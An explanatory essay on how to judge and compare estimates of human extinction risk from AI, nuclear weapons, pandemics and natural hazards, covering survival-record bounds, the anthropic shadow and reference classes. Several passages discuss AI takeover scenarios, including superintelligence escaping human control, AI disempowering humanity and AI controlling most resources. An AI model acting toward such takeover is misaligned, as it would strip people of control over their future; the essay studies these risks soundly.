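# How to Judge Estimates of Human Extinction Risk from Technology Against Other Catastrophic Risks

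## What it means for an extinction estimate to be proportionate

An estimate of human extinction risk is proportionate when it is no higher or lower than its evidence supports, and when any comparison with another risk uses the same outcome, period and conditions. Human extinction risk is the probability that no humans remain, or too few for the species to recover. Researchers, forecasters and public figures now estimate it for several technologies, chiefly artificial intelligence (AI), engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons, and compare these estimates with one another and with those for older hazards such as asteroids and volcanic eruptions. The evidence for them varies widely. Asteroid estimates can draw on crater counts, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count, so the same table may list one figure based on physics and another based on a single person's judgement.

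Public comparisons of extinction risk seldom give a probability and a period. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that called reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a "global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", with pandemics and nuclear war as the examples. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives neither a probability nor a period. It also compares extinction, which is an outcome, with pandemics and nuclear war, which are events, and humanity has survived many pandemics. Read strictly, it ranks priorities without comparing likelihoods. The headline of the press release went further ("Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War"), and some later readers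 took the statement that way. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, describes the leading laboratories and scientists as citing existential risks "comparable to nuclear war".

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, drew a very different comparison at the Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk against LeCun and Mitchell?* (von Wendt, 2023) reports that he put the probability of an existential risk from AI "as small as that of being wiped out by an asteroid". This is a viewer's paraphrase and deserves some caution, because Bengio, who spoke on the other side, had to correct his own entry in von Wendt's table. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, gives a stronger version of the remark in its *List of p(doom) values*: "less likely than an asteroid". In September 2026, LeCun made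 another comparison, calling AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

According to a comment under von Wendt's post, Max Tegmark, Bengio's partner in the debate, put the asteroid risk at 1 in 100 million. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?*, an article by a data scientist, gives two figures for the coming century: 1 in 1 million from the philosopher Toby Ord and about 1 in 300 million from Jean-Marc Salotti. LeCun's comparison could therefore imply probabilities that differ by a factor of 300. The outcome was also loosely defined. In interviews that The Hub (2023) recorded before the debate, the moderator described existential risk as the end of human civilisation or its inability to recover from a setback. Someone could believe that AI is no more likely than an asteroid to kill everyone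 and still think it much more likely to leave civilisation permanently worse off. We can't judge whether the statement or LeCun's reply to the worry is right until someone specifies the outcome, the period and the conditions.

### Outcome and period

Extinction means that no humans remain, or too few to recover; some studies set the threshold at 5,000 survivors. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential, such as people surviving but permanently losing control of their affairs. A global catastrophe does severe harm worldwide without necessarily ending the species. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a large forecasting tournament in 2022, defined it as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years.

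Every extinction is an existential catastrophe, so the probability of extinction cannot exceed the probability of existential catastrophe. Existential and global catastrophes, however, only partly overlap. A permanent loss of control in which no one died would be an existential catastrophe but would not meet the tournament's definition of a global one. A plague that killed a fifth of humanity would meet that definition, yet it might leave the long-run future intact.

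Swapping one outcome for another changes what a figure means, often without anyone noticing. Ord's best-known number, from his 2020 book *The Precipice*, is a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe over the next century. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?* reports that correctly in its opening lines, but its headline replaces existential catastrophe with extinction, which wrongly counts futures in which people survive in a ruined or subjugated state. The resulting error can be large. PauseAI's list notes that domain experts in the 2022 tournament put AI catastrophe at 12% and what the list calls "AI x-risk" at 3%.

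The informal term p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, can cause this confusion. Axios observes that some people use it to mean literal extinction and others the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a second Axios article from the same week, lists several such figures: 10–20% from Hinton for extinction, 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic that things go "really, really badly", and over 10% from Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, for human extinction within the next decade. Of the three, only Hubinger's figure specifies both an outcome and a period.

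The period matters as much as the outcome. PauseAI concedes that people often leave it out, then places the p(doom) values on one scale with the yearly risk of a shark attack. To turn an annual probability p into a probability over a century, take the chance of getting through one year, 1 − p, multiply it by itself a hundred times, and subtract the result from one:

P(century) = 1 − (1 − p)^100

A constant annual risk of 0.1% becomes a risk of about 9.5% over a century (1 − 0.999^100). If two hazards both carry this risk, quoting the annual figure for one and the century figure for the other makes the second look nearly a hundred times worse.

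The formula assumes that the risk stays the same every year, given that humanity has survived so far. This is a fair approximation for asteroids but a poor one for a changing technology. A constant 10% risk per decade would come to 65% over a century. Someone can accept the first number without accepting the second, because the danger might sit mostly in the years when the technology is new, or might grow. For such risks, it is better to state the period an estimate covers than to convert the estimate to a different period.

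### From the event to the extinction

Most hazards reach extinction in two steps. Something happens, and then it either kills everyone or does not:

P(extinction) = P(event) × P(extinction given event)

The second factor is the conditional extinction probability. Take two invented hazards. A severe crop disease has a 50% chance of striking this century, and if it strikes there is 1 chance in 100,000 that nobody survives. The extinction risk is 0.5 × 0.00001, or 1 in 200,000. An exotic weapon has only a 1% chance of ever being used, but its use would end the species 1 time in 100, which makes 1 in 10,000. The weapon is fifty times less likely to appear in the news and carries twenty times the extinction risk. (The crop disease may still be the greater worry for anyone who cares about famine, since it will probably happen.)

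LeCun's later comparison with a nuclear holocaust has this problem. Most of the probability of a nuclear holocaust may come from wars that leave survivors, so AI doom could be much less likely than a nuclear holocaust and still be the larger extinction risk.

When an estimate multiplies the probability of an event by the probability that the event would cause extinction, both factors must refer to the same event. It is easy to overstate the risk by multiplying the probability of any nuclear detonation, which is comparatively high, by the probability of extinction after an all-out exchange between the largest arsenals. Multiplying the probability of an all-out war by the lethality of a small one understates the risk.

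### Evidence, comparison and response

Disputes about extinction figures tend to run three questions together.

A proportionate estimate fits its evidence. Hinton's own estimate is 10–20%, but Axios quotes him telling CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". That does not show that 10–20% is too high. A guess of one in a hundred million about the same technology has no better support, and it is more precise about how safe we are.

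An extinction estimate is proportionate if it is compared with other risks on equal terms. The comparison can be fair even when the estimate is weak. Ord's table gives one person's judgement of each hazard over the same century, and he offers the entries as orders of magnitude. His 1 in 10 for AI can therefore be compared fairly with his 1 in 1 million for asteroids, even by a reader who doubts the AI figure. But even two carefully derived figures can be useless for comparison if one is for deaths and the other for extinction.

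The Center for AI Safety's statement was about whether the proposed response fits the risk, and the quickest replies addressed the same question. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published on the website of the group fast.ai a day after the statement, grants that recent advances may have raised the probability that a rogue AI wipes out humanity. It denies that preventing this is a global priority, because people who misuse AI through negligence or malice could do similar harm much earlier. *Munk AI debate*, an essay by a writer who puts the probability of extinction from AI at over 10% within 50 years, answers a related complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. It argues that the complaint assumes a low probability without establishing one.

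At the extremes, the probability alone seems to settle whether extinction risk deserves attention. At 10% it can't be dismissed as a distraction, and at one in a trillion there is nothing to discuss. In between, the cost of acting and its chance of success matter too. Astronomers track large asteroids even though the extinction risk is perhaps one in a million, and the programme is easy to defend because it is cheap and it works. An estimate can also be sound when the response based on it is excessive, or the reverse. Axios remarks that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, but this concerns how much risk people accept, not whether 10% is the correct figure.

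### Checks for an equal comparison

The four checks for comparing risk estimates are whether they cover the same outcome, cover the same period, make the same assumptions about precautions, and allow for model error, which is the chance that the argument behind a figure is wrong.

AI risk estimates depend heavily on assumptions about precautions that the figures alone don't show. LeCun told The Hub that making AI safe is an engineering problem like making turbojets safe, and that if it cannot be solved, "we're just not going to build it". He pointed to nuclear-powered cars and rockets, which governments and companies gave up as too dangerous. His low figure is therefore a forecast about both AI and human restraint. Tegmark, interviewed for the same series, thought that commercial pressure had already thrown the relevant caution "out the window". At the more pessimistic end, Paul Christiano,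 a former head of alignment at OpenAI who has since joined its board, wrote in September 2026 that if companies build superintelligence *without* more robust alignment, he expects a permanent loss of control, after which "most people could die". This forecast is conditional, and the outcome it describes falls short of extinction. The founder of PauseAI explains on the group's list that the 60% he does not assign to doom consists largely of "we can pause".

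So one person assumes that developers will stop in time, another assumes that they won't, and a third averages over both cases. Much of the disagreement about AI may therefore be about what companies and governments will do. Comparisons with asteroid risk are even harder, because an impact rate that Salotti or anyone else estimates from the moon's craters doesn't account for deflection missions. Comparing that rate with LeCun's figure means comparing a risk before precautions with a risk after them.

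Model error can be written as a weighted average:

P = P(argument sound) × (risk if sound) + P(argument flawed) × (risk if flawed)

Suppose LeCun is right that careful developers would bring the risk to practically zero, that we are 99% sure they will be careful, and that the chance of extinction is only 1% if they are not. The possibility of carelessness alone then contributes a risk of 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times Ord's figure for asteroids. These inputs are invented and are not evidence that AI is dangerous, but they illustrate how confident we would have to be in developers' restraint to reach an estimate of one in a million.

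The same average also lowers very high estimates. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the chance of doom at 99.99% according to Axios and at 99% according to Field. The second figure leaves humanity a chance of avoiding doom 100 times larger than the first, 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 10,000. Anyone who accepts the 99.99% figure must think it almost impossible that the argument contains a mistake, that researchers will find a solution, or that nobody will build the technology. Long arguments about unprecedented technology rarely justify that much confidence.

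### What the number refers to

Before judging whether an estimate of "1 in 6" is proportionate, we need to know what it means for an event that can happen only once. The frequency reading defines a probability as the rate at which an outcome occurs in a long run of similar cases, such as throws of a die, but there is no such run for extinction. The degree-of-belief reading, usually called Bayesian, defines it as how strongly a person expects something given what they know, which they revise as evidence comes in. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?* suggests treating Bayesian figures as a ranking, in which only the order of the hazards counts. This discards too much information, because someone deciding how much to spend on a risk needs to know whether it is ten times or ten thousand times as large as another.

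Beliefs can still be partly tested. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, defines a set of predictions as calibrated when the probabilities add up to the number of events that occur, so about sixty of a hundred events forecast at 0.6 should happen. The events can all be different, so a forecaster can build up a record without repeated trials. But calibration doesn't determine which of the events occur, and Höltgen points out that it helps only when one cares equally about each of them. A good record on elections and commodity prices therefore lends limited support to a forecast of extinction, because extinction isn't interchangeable with ordinary events.

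When past cases exist, someone must decide which of them count. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who identified probability with frequency, described this problem in *The Theory of Probability* (1949). Any single event belongs to many classes, and the outcome has a different frequency in each. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and the frequency within the chosen class is the base rate. Höltgen uses the example of Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. The figure presumably came from data on women with a particular genetic mutation. She also belonged to the class of all women, where the rate is far lower, and to narrower classes that take account of age or family history. Each rate is correct for its own class, and other doctors might reasonably have chosen a different one.

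Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that treating probabilities as degrees of belief does not remove the problem of choosing a class. Unconstrained degrees of belief avoid the problem, but they cannot guide action. Constraining them, usually with frequencies, requires choosing a class again.

The advice is of little help for human extinction. The narrowest class is *Homo sapiens*, which has one member and no extinctions. The genus *Homo* and mammals as a whole include real extinctions, but none of the extinct species had vaccines, grain stores or nuclear weapons. For AI, the candidate classes range from earlier inventions to the arrival of a more capable species, and they suggest opposite conclusions. Anyone who takes a base rate from one of these classes should explain why its members resemble the case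 at hand and how much the estimate would change if they used the next most reasonable class.

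## What the survival record of humans and other species shows

The long survival of *Homo sapiens* is evidence against a high yearly risk of extinction from natural hazards, because a species that faced such a risk would probably have died out long ago. Natural hazards are those that early humans also faced, such as asteroids, volcanic eruptions and naturally occurring disease. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the length of human survival to put a ceiling on all natural risks together, including any that nobody has thought of yet. Adding up the risks from known hazards can't do that, since the list may be incomplete.

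### Bounds from 200,000 years of survival

If the chance of natural extinction is p in each year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is

P(survival) = (1 − p)^200,000

For small p this is very nearly e^(−200,000p), where e is about 2.718. To find the annual risk at which survival would have had some chance L, set the expression equal to L and solve for p:

p ≈ −ln(L) / 200,000

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If L is one in ten, −ln(L) is 2.30 and p is 0.0000115, or 1 in 87,000. If L is one in a million, −ln(L) is 13.8 and p is 0.000069, or about 1 in 14,000. At any higher annual risk, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be less than one in a million.

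The 200,000-year figure is based on Ethiopian fossils of modern humans, which are about 195,000 years old. Earlier starting points give tighter bounds. A Moroccan fossil is about 315,000 years old, though some features of its skull are more primitive. Our ancestors split from those of the Neanderthals nearly 600,000 years ago, and the genus *Homo* is about 2 million years old. The table converts each annual bound into a risk per century.

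| Record starts with | Years | Annual risk at which survival has a 1 in 10 chance | Per century | Annual risk at which survival has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 870 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 140 |
| Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 1,370 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 230 |
| Split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 260,000 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 430 |
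| Origin of *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 1,400 |

If the annual risk were 1 in 87,000, a species would have a 10% chance of lasting this long. This doesn't mean there is a 10% chance that the risk exceeds 1 in 87,000. That probability also depends on a prior, meaning what someone believed before looking at the record. Suppose someone starts out 1,000 to 1 confident that the annual risk is 1 in 14,000 rather than close to zero. Survival is a million times likelier if the risk is close to zero, so this person should end up 1,000 to 1 confident that it is close to zero. If they had started out equally confident in a risk of 1 in 87,000, the record would only lower the odds to 100 to 1 in its favor. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore treat 1 in 14,000 as a nearly certain ceiling and claim only modest confidence for 1 in 87,000.

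The calculation bounds the average risk even if the risk rose and fell over the millennia. Applying that bound to the present assumes that natural risk is no higher now than the past average, and most criticism of the method concerns this assumption.

The bound from the genus *Homo* needs more caution than the others because it is based only on the line that led to us and leaves out the branches that died out, such as the Neanderthals. When a genus splits into many branches, one of them may well last 2 million years even if each branch has a considerable risk of extinction.

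Even the tightest bound from the survival record, 1 in 8,700 per century, is loose compared with estimates for particular hazards. Ord's estimate for asteroids is more than a hundred times lower, at 1 in a million over the coming century. The survival record cannot establish a figure that small, which has to come from counting asteroids and craters.

### Other species and mass extinctions

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked their bounds against the extinction record of other species. The highest mammalian rate they collected is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, which gives a typical species about a 1 in 560,000 chance of dying out in a given year. Another fossil estimate, for mammals of the last 66 million years, is 0.4 per million, or 1 in 2.5 million. Estimates from molecular family trees run as low as 0.023 per million, but biologists have criticised that method. All of these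 rates are well below the bound of 1 in 87,000. Humans are widespread and numerous and eat almost anything, so they should face a lower risk than the typical mammal, although large bodies and long generations are sometimes associated with higher risk.

Our closer relatives lasted for comparable periods. *Homo erectus* survived for over 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* for about 700,000. The median hominin species spans about 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps. If the risk is constant, the median lifespan is 0.69 divided by the annual risk, so these medians imply an annual risk of between 1 in 900,000 and 1 in 1.4 million. This range is close to the tightest bound in the table. It is better evidence than the survival of our own lineage because it includes lineages that died out, though our ancestors probably caused some of those extinctions.

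The mammalian and hominin figures thus comfortably support the two bounds based on 200,000 years of survival. They also support 1 in 870,000 as a plausible value for the risk, but it is doubtful as an upper bound because the highest mammalian rate exceeds it. Part of the gap may arise because a species also disappears from the fossil record when it evolves into another, even though its lineage continues.

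The rate of mass extinctions is much lower than any of the fossil-based rates above. Palaeontologists recognise five major ones in the past 541 million years, fewer than one per 100 million years. Including 13 lesser events raises the rate to about one per 30 million years. This low rate rules out frequent global catastrophes that our ancestors happened to escape, which is one way the bounds could have been badly wrong. It is weaker evidence about dangers specific to one species, such as a disease.

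### The anthropic shadow

All of this reasoning treats survival as an ordinary observation, but people can only observe a world in which observers survived. The resulting bias is called an observation selection effect. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that it makes people underestimate the risk of natural catastrophes.

Ćirković and colleagues' simplest model has one possible catastrophe, an eruption on the scale of Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago. If the eruption has a 50% chance of occurring in a million years and humans survive it one time in ten, then half of all possible histories have no eruption, 5% have an eruption that humans survive, and 45% end in extinction. Among the histories with survivors, only 0.05 / 0.55, or 1 in 11, include an eruption. Survivors who took 1 in 11 for the true chance would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5, and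 this factor grows without limit as the event becomes deadlier. The paper concluded that historical records deserve no confidence as a guide to events that would certainly kill everyone. If this is right, humanity's 200,000 years without extinction could be compatible with almost any risk.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much such an effect could weaken their bounds. They supposed that humans had to pass some further step, such as language, writing or science, before anyone could study the species' past, and asked how likely a 200,000-year record is among species that pass it. If the step happens by chance, with the same small probability each year, the correction is minor. However small that probability, the one-in-a-million bound rises only from about 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000, and the one-in-ten bound from 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 53,000. This is because a high extinction risk leaves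 little time to pass the step. If species typically died out within 1,000 years, the few that produced scientists would have done so within about 1,000 years, and those scientists would find a much shorter past than the 200,000 years we find.

The correction becomes severe only if observers can't appear early. If science always took 200,000 years to develop, every scientist would look back on at least 200,000 years of survival, whatever the risk had been, and on this method the record would be uninformative. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed schedule implausible because cultural change involves a good deal of accident. Symbolic art and advanced tools became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but some African sites have evidence of them from as early as 164,000 years ago. This makes a fixed schedule unlikely, though it doesn't show how early science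 could have developed.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Teruji Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that no correction is needed. He accepts the arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5 but denies that it gives survivors a reason to raise their estimate. To illustrate the disagreement, suppose humanity has lived through eleven periods and finds one eruption in its past. Each eruption has a 9 in 10 chance of killing everyone, and the chance of an eruption in each period is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11.

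| | If the chance is 1 in 2 | If the chance is 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Exactly one eruption, given that humanity survived | 39% | 10% |
| Both | 0.05% | 3.9% |

The middle row shows the anthropic shadow. Among survivors, a single eruption in eleven periods is about four times as likely if eruptions are common, because the survivors of a dangerous world are mostly those who were spared eruptions. But survival itself is about 280 times as likely if eruptions are rare. Together, these favour the lower chance of eruption by 72 to 1, so the observed frequency is still a good guide. Thomas thinks Ćirković and colleagues went wrong by neglecting the top row.

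The central question is whether survivors may use the top row. Thomas imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on a Mars free of eruptions and studies Earth's history. Jill could have discovered that Earth's people had died out, so nobody would object if she counted their survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything about the eruptions that Jill knows. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Neither fact is more likely under one eruption rate than another, so they should reach the same estimate.

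The usual analogies for the anthropic shadow leave out how the sample arose. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing about the diet from their long lives. If she had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, she would have learned a great deal. Thomas claims that humanity's position resembles the second case, because nothing guaranteed in advance that this planet would produce observers.

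His argument does rest on the contested principle that people should normally match their beliefs to the chances they know, which Thomas (2021) defends at length in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*. Some philosophers start instead from an imaginary state in which a person does not yet know who or when they are. Learning one's identity can then favour worlds with few people, because each person makes up a larger share of a small world's population. That could justify extra pessimism about how long humanity will last, but it would apply to Jill as much as to Jack, so it isn't the anthropic shadow. To defend the anthropic shadow, someone would have to take it as given that they are alive now and leave the odds between safe and dangerous worlds unchanged, and it is hard to see a reason for doing that.

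I find no comparable weakness in Thomas's treatment of the 200,000-year record.

The chance that a surviving species has produced scientists by now is the same whatever the natural extinction risk was, so it multiplies the likelihood of every candidate risk by the same amount and doesn't change how they compare. The original bounds therefore hold even if science always takes 200,000 years to develop. This assumes that the hazards neither sped up nor slowed the development of science, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also assume.

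A similar correction matters little in an earlier case. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom used the late formation of the Earth, rather than our survival, to show that events which sterilise a habitable planet happen at most about once per billion years. Their 95% lower limit on the typical interval is 2.5 billion years. Thomas calculates that taking survival at face value gives 4.5 billion, so the correction changes the limit by less than a factor of two.

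A species that had survived by luck would also tend to have near misses in its past. Ćirković and colleagues cite the Toba eruption, which may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people. Later evidence suggests that Toba was not a near miss. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and that most great apes show no collapse in numbers at the time.

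### Early humans and modern civilisation

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute raises a different objection in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022). He accepts that natural hazards have probably stayed about the same over human history, but points out that humanity has changed. Hunter-gatherers would hardly have noticed a solar storm like the one that disrupted telegraphs in 1859. A storm of that size could now damage power grids, satellites and pipelines, and stronger ones struck in 660 BCE, 775 and 994. A prehistoric epidemic might have killed one isolated group and left no trace, whereas the same pathogen could now spread worldwide through air travel. Baum also counts seven occasions between 1990 and 2018 when an asteroid or meteor exploding in the atmosphere prompted some kind of military reaction. A government that mistook such an explosion for an attack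 could start a nuclear war.

In these cases, present risk can't be inferred from past risk. Early humans survived one or two cycles of glaciation, but no civilisation has lived through one. Baum imagines a future population without subsistence farmers, in which a collapse of trade and industry could kill people whose ancestors would have fed themselves.

Most of Baum's examples, however, concern the collapse of civilisation, while the 2019 bounds concern extinction. Baum says that collapse is presumably more likely than extinction, and argues that it may matter almost as much because survivors might never recover. If so, a low extinction risk does not show that natural hazards pose a small existential risk, but the bound on extinction still holds. He also concedes that, because humans have survived for 200,000 years, there is probably no common natural hazard that they cannot survive.

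Snyder-Beattie and colleagues partly answer Baum's criticism as it applies to extinction itself. Anyone who claims that natural disease now carries a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of extinction must explain how modern conditions raised that risk at least 14-fold, if it used to be as high as 1 in 14,000. If it used to be 1 in 870,000, they must explain an 870-fold increase. Air travel and dense cities might increase the danger, while medicine and a population of billions spread over every continent reduce it. Baum does not estimate the net effect. His criticism is strongest when the bounds are used as a complete measure of the danger from asteroids or disease today, because they leave out any danger that modern life has added. That added danger belongs with the technological risks.

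### Eighty years of technological risk

Technological, or anthropogenic, risks have a far shorter record. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for about 80 years. To find the annual risk at which surviving that long would have had only a 5% chance, solve

(1 − p)^80 = 0.05

At the conventional 95% level, human survival since 1945 excludes only annual extinction risks above about 3.7%. The record therefore can't exclude a constant risk of 3.7% a year, which would give about a 98% chance of extinction within a century. For a technology ten years old, the limit is 26% a year, and a technology that nobody has built yet has no record.

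Survival is still modest evidence about risk, despite the anthropic shadow. Jessica Taylor's essay *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* starts with even odds that the Cold War was very dangerous, with a 1% chance of survival, or fairly safe, with a 90% chance. It assumes that people should reason as if they were randomly drawn from all the observers in their world. Surviving the Cold War then lowers the probability of the dangerous version from 50% to 1.1%. But a 1% chance of surviving some 45 years means an annual risk of nearly 10%, which the 95% limit already excludes. Survival is much weaker evidence against an annual risk of 0.1%, which humanity would have had a 92% chance of surviving.

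Laplace's rule of succession uses the same record to give a single estimate in place of a limit. After n years without the event, the rule puts its probability in the next year at

P(next year) = 1 / (n + 2)

With n = 80, the rule gives a 1 in 82 (1.2%) risk of extinction in the next year and a 55% risk over the next century. A constant annual risk of 1.2% would give 71% over the century, but under the rule each further year of survival lowers the estimate. The rule follows from a uniform prior, which treats every annual risk between 0 and 100% as equally likely before the first year. Someone with that prior would have put the chance of extinction in 1945 alone at 50%. Few people who think about nuclear weapons believe the risk was that high, and the 55% mostly reflects that starting assumption.

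A different prior greatly changes the result. Suppose someone in 1945 had given even odds to two possibilities: that nuclear weapons could not cause extinction, or that their annual risk was somewhere between 0 and 100%, with every value equally likely, as Laplace assumed. After 80 years without extinction, the odds would be 81 to 1 in favour of the first. The second would have a probability of 1 in 82, and if it were true, the risk for the next year would also be 1 in 82. Multiplying the two gives an estimated risk of about 1 in 6,700.

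The 95% limit needs no prior, because it depends only on how probable the record would be at each level of risk. Interpreting it as a 95% probability that the true risk is below 3.7% does require a prior. That interpretation is roughly correct under Laplace's uniform prior but can be far off under others.

Baum uses another formula for events that have never happened, 1 / (3n), where n is the number of years without the event. It gives about 1 in 600,000 a year for natural extinction over 200,000 years, and about 1 in 230 a year for the 77 years of nuclear weapons up to 2022. The second figure is more than two thousand times the first only because the record is shorter, which makes a high risk harder to rule out but is not evidence of one. The formula would give the same 1 in 230 for microwave ovens, which also date from 1945, because it uses only the length of the record.

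Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think technological risks are probably larger than natural ones, but they acknowledge that this judgement relies far more on speculation. Their example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious bound on natural risk. But the comparison depends on the one-in-a-thousand figure, which is an assumption. If only one nuclear war in a million caused extinction, the risk would have been about 1 in 3 million, lower than every annual bound from the survival record.

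## Reference classes for technologies without precedent

Anyone who wants a base rate for a technology that nobody has built must estimate it from other cases. The fullest attempt to do this for AI is Zachary Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), which considers superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI). He collected dozens of frequencies, sorted them into six classes and asked what each class suggests about human extinction and about the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control.

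His range for AI-caused extinction by 2070 is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. His range for the share of resources AI will control is 5% to 60%, with averages from about 16% to 26%. He concludes that existential risk, which includes permanent disempowerment, should lie between the two. Extinction risk is a lower limit because existential risk includes extinction by definition. The upper limit is less certain, because a share of resources isn't a probability, and AI systems could run a quarter of the economy on their owners' instructions without disempowering anybody.

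The table gives his averages over fifty years.

| Class | What he counted | Extinction | Control of resources, or transformation | Supposed resemblance to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other alleged extinction threats | Asteroids, supernovae, bioweapons, nuclear war and others with some empirical estimate | 0.005% | – | People argue that it could end humanity |
| More capable species | Large animals that died out after humans arrived, mammals now under threat, island birds exposed to invasive mammals | 6.7% | 6% | A newcomer outdoes the species already there |
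| Past inventions | Inventions that might have seemed deadly or world-changing | 3.9% | 14% | It is a powerful new technology |
| AI systems so far | Incidents since 1982, forecasts of automation | 0.07% | 31% | It is an earlier stage of the same technology |
| Defective products | Recalls of cars, drugs and meat | 2.3% | – | People design it and may get it wrong |
| Governments and corporations | Their shares of spending, jobs and assets | – | 20% | A collective can outthink any one person |

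The study is rough, as he says. The 31% figure for AI's share of the economy is lower than the smallest figure used to produce it, 34%. Also, the fifty-year period for species and inventions starts when the newcomer arrives, so applying those rates to 2070 treats superhuman AI as though it had arrived around 2020. The rates are therefore, if anything, too high for 2070.

Several entries in the class of alleged threats come from a report that counted permanent collapse of civilisation together with extinction, which raises the rate. The class also leaves out threats that nobody has managed to estimate empirically, including AI.

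### Species displaced by more capable ones

In Nick Bostrom's version of the species analogy, the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and the fate of humans could come to depend on machines in the same way. Between about 38,000 and 2,000 BCE, half of all species of megafauna (the largest land animals) and two-thirds of their genera died out soon after humans reached them. If every mammal species now under threat disappeared within a century, 16% of all mammal species would be lost.

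Freitas-Groff gets from there to 6.7% mainly by averaging across species. Humans are one of eight living great ape species, and he knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven, so the average great ape species eliminated 6.25% of megafauna. Averaging across all 450 primate species gives 0.11%. He also includes invasive mammals, which bring new abilities to an ecosystem without being more intelligent in general. Each predator introduced to an island raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, and introduced herbivores had no effect.

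The division matters more than anything else in the calculation. The divided figure describes what usually happens when a new ape appears, whereas people who worry about AI have in mind a newcomer that surpasses everything else alive, as humans did. On their view, the relevant figure is the undivided 50%. He counters with an observation by Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a long report on power-seeking AI: chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. A gap in intelligence is therefore not enough unless it is the right kind of gap, and averaging over apes is a crude way of expressing our uncertainty about whether AI will have it.

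He also had to decide how to measure time, because the prehistoric extinctions took millennia. If AI changes the world only as fast as a biological species does, the rates based on humans are close to zero for its first fifty years. If the speed of change is proportional to the computation AI performs, fifty years is more than enough time for the whole effect. He puts some weight on both assumptions.

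Disease, predation and over-hunting caused the old extinctions, and people expect nothing like them from AI. One reply is that these were all cases of one species using its surroundings without regard for its neighbours, which is also the worry about AI. A more serious difference is that we, unlike mammoths, are designing the potential threat. We are also far from a typical large mammal, so the share of such species that died out is a poor guide to our chances. A narrower class would be the other species of *Homo*, of which perhaps one in 18, the Neanderthals, died out because of modern humans. That gives about 6% again, but researchers dispute why the Neanderthals died out, and some of the other lineages disappeared partly by interbreeding.

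### Inventions and failed doomsday predictions

People have often predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong, which some take as evidence against new predictions. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* recounts a version of this argument by Ryan Briggs, who compares warnings about AI to religious prophecies of upheaval caused by superhuman beings. *Memetic Judo #1* considers the argument a valid but weak induction from past failures. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* goes further and argues that any estimate of the threat from technology should start from zero because the base rate of human extinction is zero.

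Zero occurrences don't imply zero probability. Freitas-Groff handles the same record with a formula much like Laplace's rule. If humanity has survived n inventions that might have seemed capable of ending it, the chance that the next one does so is

P(next invention) = 1 / (2n + 2)

Under the Jeffreys prior, a standard starting point for an unknown probability, the estimated chance that a new invention causes extinction averages one half before any evidence and 1/(2(n + 1)) after humanity has survived n inventions. One way to estimate n is to go through a list of historic inventions and pick out those for which one can construct a story of near-extinction. Over fifty years, the results imply about nine survived inventions when grouped into broad categories, which gives 5%. Counting inventions singly raises n to about 81 and lowers the result to 0.6%. A third method, based on how many emerging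 technologies now attract plausible claims of extinction risk, implies an n of about seven and gives 6.3%.

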